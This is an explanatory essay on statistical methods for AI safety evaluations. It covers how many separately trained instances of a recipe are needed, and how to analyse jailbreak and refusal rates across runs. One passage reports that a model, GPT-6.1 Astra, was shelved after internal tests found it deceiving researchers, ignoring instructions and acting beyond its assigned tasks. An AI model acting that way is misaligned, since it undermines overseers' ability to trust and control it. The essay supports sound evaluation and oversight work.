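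Choice and chance can also interact. In every row, instance 4 has the lowest rate under judge A and instance 5 has the lowest under judge B. A laboratory that wants to release the safest of the five needs people to label a sample of answers from instances 4 and 5, because more training runs will not show which judge is more accurate.

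## How many instances are enough, and how should the results be analysed?

The number of instances a laboratory needs depends on what it wants to know about its recipe. For the small models that Chang and colleagues trained, three pretraining runs estimate a recipe's average jailbreak failure rate with a standard error of about two percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take twelve runs. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Even if ten runs all produce good models, the recipe could still produce a bad one a quarter of the time.

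### A score as a sum of effects

A laboratory pretrains R models from one recipe, post-trains each of them with P seeds, and collects n answers from each of the R × P instances. A *nested model* treats the failure rate measured on each instance as a sum:

measured rate = recipe's mean + run effect + post-training effect + sampling error

The run effect is the amount by which one pretraining run raises or lowers the rate, and all P instances built on that run share it. The post-training effect is specific to a single instance. All these effects are zero on average and independent of one another.

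Averaging k independent quantities divides their variance by k. The laboratory's overall average contains R run effects, R × P post-training effects and R × P × n answers, so

standard error² = σ²_run / R + σ²_post / (R × P) + σ²_answer / (R × P × n)

where each σ² is the variance from one source. The number of answers appears only in the last term. Collecting more of them can shrink that term to almost nothing, but the first two stay as they were. In the same way, extra post-training seeds do nothing to the first term, which only more pretraining runs can reduce.

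In the jailbreak experiments, the effects of pretraining runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and those of post-training seeds 2.1. The standard error is therefore 3.44 points with one instance and 1.99 with three pretraining runs that have one post-training seed each. With three post-training seeds on a single run, it is still about 3.0 (calculated from the formula, since Chang and colleagues report 3.11 for two seeds and 2.93 for four). Even unlimited post-training seeds on that run would leave an error of 2.7 points. These figures use the judge's uncorrected labels, which roughly double the failure rates and therefore the errors.

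Sampling noise adds little to the error here. With 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts, it contributed 0.15 points. With one answer per prompt, it would contribute 0.15 × √20, or 0.67 points, and the error for one instance would rise from 3.44 to 3.50. The other 19 answers per prompt helped to compare instances prompt by prompt, but they barely improved the estimate of the recipe's average.

The formula also treats the prompts as fixed. If the claim is about all prompts of a certain kind, the formula needs another term, the variance between prompts divided by the number of prompts. More instances do not shrink this term, because every instance answers the same prompts. In the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, failure rates varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 35 points. A test with 3,212 independent prompts would add an error of 35/√3,212, or 0.6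 points, and one with 200 would add 2.5 points. The real error is higher, because many of the prompts share a template. A laboratory with only 200 prompts should probably write more before it pays for another pretraining run.

### Choosing the number of runs

The table combines the standard errors with the processor time required. Pretraining one of these models takes about 745 processor hours, post-training it takes 30, and generating and judging its answers takes 2. The last two rows apply the formula to designs that Chang and colleagues did not measure.

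| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds per run | Standard error | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 points | 777 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 | 873 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 | 1,554 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 2,331 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 | 2,619 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.72 | 3,108 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.99 | 9,324 |

Three runs with four post-training seeds each give a slightly smaller error than four runs with one seed each, and cost 16% less. For a fixed budget, the best number of post-training seeds per run is

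P = √( (σ²_post / σ²_run) × (cost of a pretraining run / cost of a post-training run) )

which comes to about 3.7 here. As pretraining gets more expensive relative to post-training, the best P rises. But it never replaces the need for several runs, since P has no influence on the first term.

Comparing two recipes takes more runs than measuring one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of seeds per recipe:

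number of seeds = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the recipes. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 1.28 gives the study a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Their Greek-language models had a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy, so they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, which in both cases was more than they could run.

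With the jailbreak figure of 3.44 points, a laboratory would need about 3 separately pretrained instances per recipe to detect a difference of 10 points, about 10 for a difference of 5 points, and about 62 for a difference of 2 points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

These numbers apply only to the jailbreak test. Chang and colleagues found that the rate of unnecessary refusals on harmless prompts varied more between pretraining runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The error is 4.51 points with one run, and six runs are needed to bring it below 2 points. A laboratory that chooses its number of runs for the jailbreak test may therefore have too few to measure unnecessary refusals.

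### When the spread itself is uncertain

All these calculations need a value for the spread between runs, and an estimate from only a few runs is poor. The table shows two consequences, assuming that the results follow a normal distribution. The second column gives the number of standard errors that a 95% interval for the mean extends on each side of the estimate, which would be 1.96 if the spread were known. The third column gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimated one.

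| Runs | Multiplier for the mean | True standard deviation, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.45 to 32 times |
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 times |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.76 to 1.5 times |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated their 4.4 points from three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 28 points. With that range, the number of seeds needed for their largest effect, which they calculated as 11, could be as low as 3 or as high as 400. Their conclusion that they had too few runs is still reasonable, but 11 is only a rough guide.

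Going from two runs to three cuts the multiplier from 12.7 to 4.3, and going to five cuts it to 2.8. After ten, more runs help mainly by reducing the standard error. Two runs are therefore a poor way to estimate an average, although they can show that a result is unstable.

Chang and colleagues estimated the spread by pooling 75 pretraining runs across 25 recipes, which gave them a usable error for a recipe with only three runs. A developer could do the same with its own past recipes if it had trained some of them more than once. Pooling assumes that results vary about equally between runs of each recipe, so it would understate the risk of a new recipe that occasionally goes badly wrong.

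### Ruling out rare bad runs

An average, with or without an error bar, says little about rare failures. If each run independently has a probability q of going wrong, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − q)ⁿ. The conventional upper limit for q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of them bad | Highest rate of bad runs still plausible |
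|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a bad outcome appears in none of n runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about ten. Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds per model in their study of insecure code, so they could have missed a bad outcome that occurs in most runs.

The limit is the highest failure rate that fits the results, not a best guess. A recipe that never fails would also produce ten good runs, and a developer with other reasons to expect stability can reasonably believe the rate is well below 26%. But those reasons have to come from outside the ten runs. If one of the ten runs fails, the limit rises to 39%.

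The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If something in pretraining decides whether a model goes wrong, five post-training runs on the same pretrained weights will all go well or all go badly, so they count as one run and the limit is 95% instead of 45%. The limit also depends on how reliably the test detects a bad model. A test that catches only half of them doubles the limit after ten runs, to 52%. Better prompts or a better judge can improve detection without more training runs.

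### Analysing the results

The simplest valid analysis reduces each pretraining run to one number before calculating anything else. In the invented example below, a laboratory has three pretraining runs with two post-training seeds each and collects 1,000 answers per instance.

| | First post-training seed | Second post-training seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Run 2 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
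| Run 3 | 16% | 18% | 17% |

The three run averages have a mean of 13% and a standard deviation of 4 points, so the standard error is 4/√3, or 2.3 points. With the multiplier of 4.3 for three runs, the 95% interval is 13% ± 9.9 points. Treating the six instances as independent would give ± 3.9 points, and pooling all 6,000 answers would give ± 0.9 points. Only the first interval accounts for the laboratory having done just three pretraining runs with the recipe.

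The same table can be used to estimate the *variance components*, which are the variances due to each source. The two post-training seeds differ by 2, 0 and 2 points across the three pretraining runs, and half the average squared difference gives a post-training variance of 1.33. The run averages have a variance of 16, which includes half the post-training variance because each average covers two seeds. Subtracting that half leaves 15.3 for the pretraining runs. The standard deviations are about 3.9 points between pretraining runs and 1.2 between post-training seeds, so if the laboratory can afford more training, it should add a pretraining run rather than more post-training seeds.

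#### The multi-bootstrap

Averaging by run ignores the limited number of prompts. The multi-bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues developed for their 25 BERT models, handles both. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data at hand, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. The multi-bootstrap draws models and test items separately:

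1. Put the scores in a grid with one row for each pretraining run and one column for each prompt.
2. Draw as many rows as the grid has, at random and with replacement, and then do the same for the columns.
3. Average the scores where the drawn rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval.

The method does not assume that scores are normally distributed, and it works even if each pretrained model is fine-tuned only once. Sellam and colleagues describe three kinds of study that can use it. The first compares a set of models with one baseline, such as human performance, and treats the models and test items as random but the baseline as fixed. The second is *paired*, meaning that researchers apply a change to each pretrained model and compare it with its unchanged version. The third is *unpaired* and compares two separate sets of pretraining runs.

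Pairing can save a lot of training, because a run effect that is the same with and without the change cancels out. With three pretraining runs and the jailbreak figures, the standard error of an unpaired difference is √2 × 1.99, or 2.8 points. The standard error of a paired difference would be 1.7 points if the run effects cancelled completely, but they probably won't. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training, the old and new versions of one pretraining run had a correlation of 0.558 across prompts, compared with 0.470 for versions built on different runs. Sharing a run raised the correlation by about 0.09, roughly half the increase seen when the safety data were also the same. These correlations describe which prompts succeed, not average success rates, but they suggest that pairing helps less when the change is large.

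The multi-bootstrap works poorly with few runs. It computes their spread as though they were the whole population, which multiplies the run part of the standard error by √((R − 1)/R), where R is the number of runs. With three runs, this makes that part 18% too small, and three runs also estimate the spread poorly. The method also cannot draw a kind of model that is missing from the grid. If all ten runs went well, every resample will contain only good runs, so the multi-bootstrap cannot replace the limit for rare failures.

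#### Mixed models and reliability

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend *linear mixed effects models*, a form of multilevel model that combines fixed and random effects. For two safety recipes tested on the same prompts, such a model could be

score = β + β_c × c + run effect + post-training effect + prompt effect + error

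where c is 0 for the old recipe and 1 for the new one, and β_c is the difference between the recipes. The researcher fits the model once without β_c and once with it, and compares how probable the data are under each version. If they are far less probable without β_c, the recipes differ. A further term can test whether the difference depends on a property of the prompt, for example whether a new recipe helps more with jailbreaks than with plain requests.

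The simplest version in the paper has an effect for each test sentence but none for each trained model. A thousand scores from one model then count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence about the training method, which is the mistake that Clark described for words. A safety evaluator who adopts the method needs to add an effect for each trained model. Hagmann and colleagues also concentrate on variation in training settings rather than seeds. The mathematics is the same, but researchers choose the settings, so treating them as random draws needs a justification that treating seeds this way does not.

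They also propose a reliability coefficient:

φ = variance between test items / total variance

One scale they cite rates values below 50% as poor, 50% to 75% as moderate, 75% to 90% as good and anything higher as excellent. The coefficient shows only whether a score depends mostly on the test item or on the circumstances of training, so it can be high even when the recipe's average is uncertain. For the jailbreak models, the variance in failure rates was about 1,220 squared points between prompts but only about 12 between the instances' averages. The variance between instances would lower φ by less than one percentage point, yet it accounts for all of the 3.44-point error in estimating the recipe's average from one instance. For a claim about an average rate, the standard error is the better number to report.

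A coefficient of this kind is appropriate for claims about *which* prompts succeed. Chang and colleagues calculated how well each prompt's failure rate, averaged over a few instances, represents its failure rate for the recipe. The reliability was 0.759 for one instance, 0.863 for two pretraining runs and 0.904 for three. By the same formula, unlimited post-training seeds on one pretraining run would raise reliability to only about 0.82, less than adding a second pretraining run would.

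### What repeated training costs

Sellam and colleagues estimated that each BERT pretraining run took 1,728 hours on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, or about 43,000 hours for all 25. The ten 7-billion-weight models that Chang and colleagues cite, trained by Madaan and colleagues, took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips. Even if none of those ten runs had gone wrong, the rate of bad runs could still have been as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs with no bad runs among them, which would need 885,000 hours, or about a century on one chip.

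Sharing pretrained models reduces the compute needed. Chang and colleagues used a public collection, so their main experiment took only about 5,000 processor hours, for post-training and testing. Pretraining the 75 models would have taken about 56,000 more. No such collection exists for a developer's unreleased recipe unless the developer creates one.

Another way to reduce computation is to repeat only part of the procedure. Developers usually try many settings before a final training run, and chance affects which settings they choose. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, ran one 500-trial search for good settings, then retrained 50 times with those settings. Repeating the search for each retraining would have taken 25,000 trials. With this *partial randomisation*, all 50 models depend on the chance result of one search,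 so averaging them cannot remove its effect. This is a problem for a claim about a method that other people will tune themselves, but not for a claim about a recipe, which includes the settings.

Raste and colleagues also compared the effect of the training seed with that of the random split into training and test data. For a small neural network trained on Californian house prices, the test error had a range of 0.0185 across 50 seeds and 0.0621 across different splits. Some splits were easier for every type of model they tried, so they advise using the same split for all the models in a comparison. A new split changes the training data as well as the test, and these models are tiny, so the ratio is not evidence about language models. The advice still applies to them, because giving all instances the same prompts removes a source of error from the comparison without extra work.

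### Cheaper substitutes

Repeating only post-training is the most practical substitute because it costs much less than pretraining, but it measures only one of the two training terms in the formula. How much this omission matters for average rates is less certain than the figures of 2.7 and 2.1 points suggest. The run variance exceeded the post-training variance by 3.1 squared points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.9, so the two could be equal. Even if they are, using four post-training seeds instead of one would reduce the error for a single pretraining run by only about a fifth.

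Small models are cheap enough to pretrain many times, but the spread in failure rates between instances does not seem to carry over to larger models in a simple way. Chang and colleagues tested twelve instances of one recipe at each of three sizes. The average failure rates spanned 5.9 points for models with 150 million weights, 14.0 points for 300 million and 5.7 points for a billion. Some of the smaller models came from longer training runs that may have used a different learning-rate schedule, which could have inflated the 14.0-point spread. Small models also poorly predict which jailbreaks will work on larger ones. Their failure rates had a correlation of 0.318 (150 million weights) and 0.438 (300 million) with those of a separately released billion-weight model with nearly the same post-training, compared with 0.672 for the billion-weight instances. A small-scale study can therefore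 show a developer that a recipe is unstable, but it is much weaker evidence that the full-size recipe is stable.

A third option is to test several neighbouring copies of a model saved during training. This takes little extra work, because developers routinely save such copies, and it shows whether a score fluctuates from one step to the next. But neighbouring copies share nearly all their training history and therefore the same run effect, so averaging their scores cannot remove it. Differences between their scores also reflect both chance and progress, since later copies have had more training. Copies from one run also cannot show how the timing of a problem varies between runs, as it did for Qwen3-235B in the insecure-code experiments.

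The spread between instances from one pretraining run is a lower limit on the spread between instances from different runs, because the latter also differ in their pretraining. No fixed factor converts one into the other. For average failure rates on jailbreaks, the full spread between instances was 1.6 times the spread from post-training alone, and on harmless prompts it was 2.4 times. For disagreement about which jailbreaks work, measured by how far the correlation falls below 1, the ratio was about twelve.

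A lower limit is still useful when it is large. If post-training seeds alone change a refusal rate by five points, the developer knows, without a second pretraining run, that one instance cannot support a claim of a two-point improvement. A small spread between post-training seeds does not show that one instance is enough, because it is only a lower limit.

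## Which safety claims need many instances, and which need only one?

A claim that a particular released model is safe enough requires thorough testing of only that instance. A claim that a recipe reliably produces safe models requires testing several training runs of that recipe, and a claim that a safety method works in general requires testing instances from several recipes. Most evaluations test one instance per recipe, so they support claims about released models much better than claims about how to make safe models.

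### Classifiers and learning algorithms

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, drew this distinction between questions about a *classifier*, a fixed function that assigns each example to a class, and questions about a *learning algorithm*, which takes labelled examples and produces a classifier. In one hypothetical example, a medical company trains a blood-cell classifier and sells it as part of an instrument, so it needs to know how accurate that one classifier is. In another, a software company sells an email program that uses the messages each user flags to learn to filter junk. Every customer ends up with a different classifier, so the company has to choose a good learning algorithm.

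A chatbot that a developer trains once and offers to everyone is like the blood-cell instrument, while a training method that other laboratories will apply to their own models is like the junk-mail filter. A recipe corresponds only roughly to a learning algorithm, because a recipe fixes the data, whereas Dietterich asked how well an algorithm does on new training sets of the same size.

Dietterich listed four sources of random variation that can mislead a comparison of two algorithms:

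- which examples are in the test;
- which examples are in the training set;
- randomness inside the algorithm, such as random initial weights;
- wrong labels on test examples.

In a safety evaluation, the test examples are prompts and the wrong labels are the judge's mistakes. Researchers can deal with both by studying the test. Dietterich wrote that to deal with the other two sources, they have to run the learning algorithm several times and measure how much the resulting classifiers vary.

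One of the tests in the paper, McNemar's test, shows how much a single pair of models can support. It ignores the examples that both models get right or both get wrong. If a is the number that only the first model gets wrong, and b the number that only the second gets wrong, the statistic is

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and 60 prompts get a harmful answer only from the first model and 35 only from the second. The statistic is 24²/95, or about 6.1, so the second model is probably safer on prompts of this kind. Dietterich warned that the test does not measure variation from the training set or from the algorithm's internal randomness. Researchers should use it to compare algorithms only if they believe that both are small.

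Dietterich nevertheless recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that researchers can run only once, because it was the only one of the paper's five tests that suited a single run and had an acceptable rate of false alarms. For algorithms that can be run ten times, Dietterich preferred a test that splits the data in half five times and trains on each half. The advice for a single run does not apply to recipes whose instances vary as much as the jailbreak models did. In the earlier example of two equally safe recipes, comparing one instance of each gave a false alarm 41% of the time.

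Dietterich also asked which of two algorithms would do better in new areas of application, given results from several existing ones. He called this perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. The closest question in AI safety is whether a method that worked on a few recipes will work on others.

### What to sample for each claim

| Claim | What the tester has to sample | What one instance can show |
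|---|---|---|
| This released model is safe enough | Prompts, answers and conditions of use | How this model behaves, as far as the test can detect |
| This recipe yields safe models | Separate training runs | That the recipe can produce a safe model, or an unsafe one |
| This safety method works across recipes | Recipes, each trained with and without the method | Almost nothing without a second instance for comparison |

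A test of the released model doesn't need to estimate variation between instances, because there is only one such model. The choice of prompts and judges can still leave large uncertainty. If 3,000 independent prompts produce no harmful answer, a failure rate of 0.1% is still plausible, which would mean 1,000 failures per million similar requests. Testing more prompts, or harder ones, would reduce that uncertainty, but training more instances would not. The developer also has to test the weights it will release, with the safeguards and settings users will get.

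One instance can refute a claim about a recipe much more easily than it can confirm one. A single unsafe model disproves the claim that the recipe always yields safe models. But one run gives little information about how often the recipe fails. At the usual 95% confidence level, a failure rules out only failure rates below 5%, and a success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

A claim about a method needs many instances, but it doesn't necessarily need many from each recipe. Suppose a laboratory trains k pairs of instances, one with the method and one without, for each of R recipes. If the method's true effect varies between recipes, then

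standard error² = σ²_effect / R + 2σ²_instance / (R × k)

where σ_effect is the standard deviation of the true effect across recipes and σ_instance is the spread between instances of one recipe. Take 3.44 points for the spread between instances, as in the jailbreak experiments, and an invented 5 points for the variation in the effect. The laboratory can afford 12 pairs.

| Recipes | Pairs per recipe | Standard error of the average effect |
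|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 4 | 3.2 points |
| 12 | 1 | 2.0 points |

Training one pair for each of 12 recipes gives the best estimate of the average effect, because each new recipe also samples the training randomness again. But if the method seems to fail on one recipe, the laboratory cannot tell whether the method does not suit that recipe or the run was unlucky. Repeating a few pairs would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers also rarely choose recipes at random, so the average applies only to recipes similar to the ones they tried.

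### Reasons to test one instance

Users interact only with the released weights, so a developer can decide whether to release a model using evidence about that model alone. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had been due to launch in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

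Other training runs could not have made this model acceptable, so the decision did not depend on them, but they could have helped explain the failure. If most runs of the same recipe would have behaved this way, OpenAI needs to change the recipe. If GPT-6.1 Astra was an unusually bad run, another run might pass. But a developer that reruns a recipe until a model passes is relying heavily on its test to catch every bad model.

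Another reason is that the same resources might be more useful elsewhere. Adding one more instance to the jailbreak experiments takes as much compute as repeating the whole test of an existing instance almost 400 times. A laboratory wouldn't learn much from that many repetitions, but it could use the resources for new kinds of prompts, longer conversations or human checks of the judge, which would clearly do more than another instance to support a claim about the released model.

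A developer may also never reuse the exact training procedure for a leading model. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the pause to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. When a developer changes its procedure partway through like this, few people will need to know what repeating it exactly would have produced. But developers do reuse parts of the procedure, including safety data and training methods, and claims about those parts still need more than one instance.

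Finally, repeated runs share the same errors in the data and the judge. In the jailbreak experiments, the judge's error was much larger than the spread between instances, so training ten instances instead of one would hardly have made the estimated failure rate more accurate. A laboratory should check its judge before it trains more instances.

This argument is weaker when comparing recipes, because much of the judge error they share cancels out. Chance differences between instances remain, and only more instances can reduce their effect.

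### Reasons to test several

The case for several instances is clearest when other people will reuse a method or rely on an explanation. Chang and colleagues criticise three kinds of safety research for evaluating a single saved model yet treating the jailbreaks that work on it as a consequence of its pretraining data and safety training. The three are benchmarks that measure how often attacks succeed, searches for prompts that break safeguards, and studies of the refusal direction inside a model. The measurements can still be accurate. A benchmark that ranks ten released models shows users which of the ten resists its attacks best. It becomes misleading when a reader credits the top model's training data or safety method for the result.

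Other instances can also be evidence about the released one if the safety test is imperfect. Suppose a test catches half of all badly misaligned models and never rejects a good one. If the recipe goes wrong in 10% of runs, a model that passes the test still has a 5.3% chance of being bad (0.05/0.95). If the recipe goes wrong in only 1% of runs, the chance is 0.5%. Given the recipe's record, the model is about ten times less likely to be bad in the second case, even if the weights and the test result are the same in both. If the test caught every bad model, the record would add nothing.

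This benefit is hard to obtain in practice. Even with a perfect test, ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 training runs that all pass. Few developers could train a large model that many times, and the cheaper substitutes are weaker evidence about the full training recipe.

If a developer tests every model before release, a rare bad run that fails the test costs money but harms no user, as with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. But developers also use their models internally, where a misaligned one could do damage before any public release. OpenAI has adopted what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra and similar models. Testing this early reduces the risk from a bad run without requiring a second run, but only if the test detects the problem.

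A model's safety results also don't automatically apply to a retrained or updated version. How much carries over depends on what changed. In the jailbreak experiments, a new post-training seed hardly affected which prompts worked, but new safety data on the same pretrained weights had a larger effect than a new pretraining run. Old results are therefore a poor guide to a model with new safety data, even if its pretrained weights are the same.

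This is a good reason to test every new model, but not to train several copies of each. Testing a model costs far less than training it, so a developer that has already retrained its model can measure the new instance directly. It needs several instances only to predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet, for example when it promises that future versions will meet the same standard.

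### How developers and researchers report single runs

System cards describe released models, so their main results concern one instance, such as the final snapshot of Claude Fable 5.1. That instance is the right one to test, and the published rates are evidence about how it will behave for users.

Claims about what caused a result are harder to support. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions new safety training techniques in the same sentence. Tests of the two released models can settle that comparison, but a reader might also conclude that the techniques caused the improvement. Refusal rates in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests differ by 32.5 points between the two models, far more than chance in training is likely to explain. However, the models probably differ in many other ways, so the gap does not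 show how much the new techniques contributed.

Some repeated measurements in system cards are easy to mistake for repeated training. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compares how eight developers try to bring out the full abilities of their models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It mentions "pass@5" results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a pass@5 test, a model succeeds at a task if at least one of five attempts works. All five attempts come from the same weights, so they capture sampling noise but not variation between instances.

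Research papers more often make claims about methods, and some disclose that they rely on single runs. Baines and colleagues list "one seed per cell in most places" among the limitations of their study of alignment midtraining. In one experiment, they trained three models with 12, 31 and 110 billion weights on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight special rules. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that followed four of the rules. All three models' use of the other four rules fell during fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues note that the 95% intervals for these results come from a single midtraining seed per model and a single fine-tuning seed per condition.

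The intervals therefore account for the choice of test problems but not for chance in training. Because the three models were trained separately, their agreement is some protection against an unlucky run. But if the use of the rules were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, it would fall in all three models one time in eight. The result is suggestive, but two or three more models would make it much more convincing. The paper's main finding, that a few conflicting examples can override midtraining, has better support because the effects are large and recur across model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

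The practice also occurs outside safety research. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change to reinforcement learning for AI agents that stops long attempts at a task from counting more than short ones. Its main comparisons use only seed 0. On simulated household tasks, the method raised the success rate from 73.4% to 82.8% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and from 74.2% to 81.2% for one with 3 billion. An appendix reports experiments with two seeds for some settings. For the larger model on household tasks, the average result is still better with the method. For the smaller model on a shopping task, success with the method was higher at the end of training but lower on average across training.

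When a report names the seed, readers at least know that the result comes from one run, but they don't know how much another run might have differed.

### Carrying results from one model to another under EU rules

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for when a developer may rely on an earlier model's assessment. The code is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

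Under the Code, a developer can use a model as a *safe reference model* if it has gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or was on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

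1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain in capability that does not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

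The status exempts the developer from having independent outsiders evaluate the new model for that risk. If the reference model later loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

These conditions seem meant mainly for models weaker than the reference or closely related to it. The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not need to start again for Sonnet.

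The reasoning works well for dangerous *capabilities*. If the larger model cannot help someone build a weapon, a less capable one probably can't either. The Code also lists *propensities*, such as tendencies to deceive or to act against human intentions, as sources of risk. A lower benchmark score gives little assurance about propensities, because a weaker model can be more inclined to deceive.

A second instance of the reference model's recipe would probably have average scores close to the reference model's, and its developer would know of no difference in data, architecture or safeguards. It might therefore meet all three conditions even if chance in training had given it worse tendencies, since nobody would know about those tendencies before testing for them. The Code partly addresses this by requiring "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. It gives measurement error and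 missing information about the reference model as examples, but does not mention variation between training runs. A developer that has never trained a recipe twice would also have little basis for choosing the margin.

A separate rule, Measure 7.6 in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers changes to models already on the market. Developers must update their risk report if a change, such as further post-training, materially undermines the reasons for considering the model safe. If they made such a change deliberately and plan to release it, they must complete a full assessment first. They don't have to repeat every test, but they may reuse parts of earlier assessments only where they are still appropriate.

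The Code's appendix on evaluations also requires reproducibility and a compute budget that allows for "re-runs". Both requirements concern evaluations, which a developer can repeat on one instance. The appendix requires access to more than one version of a model where appropriate, including the version with the fewest safety measures, but that version is used to reveal the model's full capabilities and is not a second training run of the same recipe.

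### Stability requirements in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the stability of a learning algorithm from the stability of a trained model, much as Dietterich separated algorithms from classifiers. In a concept paper with guidance for machine learning in aviation, EASA sets these objectives for companies that seek approval:

| Objective | What the company should provide | Sources of disturbance that EASA names |
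|---|---|---|
| LM-07-SL | Evidence that the training process is reproducible | Mainly overly complex models, whose results depend too much on the particular training data |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Replaced data points, noise and labelling errors; possibly also random initial weights, optimisation methods and the tuning of settings |
| LM-12 | Tests of the trained model's stability | Changes in its input during operation, such as sensor noise |

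A company can meet LM-12 with one instance, by testing it in normal conditions and in rare or extreme ones. For LM-11, the natural method is to train the model again with altered data or new initial weights and compare the results. EASA does not say how many times to retrain it. It says that random initial weights "may" be considered, so a company could apparently analyse only the effect of errors in the data and ignore seeds.

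The same guidance expects companies to verify that they have completed every step of data management and learning, which EASA says supports confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". This view resembles the argument that a recipe's record is evidence about the released model when tests are imperfect. The same process can still produce different models, so EASA's statement should not be taken to mean that the process fully determines the behaviour.

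Aviation's approach would be hard to apply to the largest language models. A network that recognises runways in camera images, for example, is small enough to retrain many times, and its developer can specify the conditions in which it will operate. General-purpose models are far more expensive to retrain, and people use them in ways that nobody listed in advance. LM-11 is easier to apply to the shorter stages of their training. For example, a developer could repeat safety post-training with new seeds or slightly altered data.

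The concept paper is guidance and not yet law. In response to the AI Act, EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited public comments.
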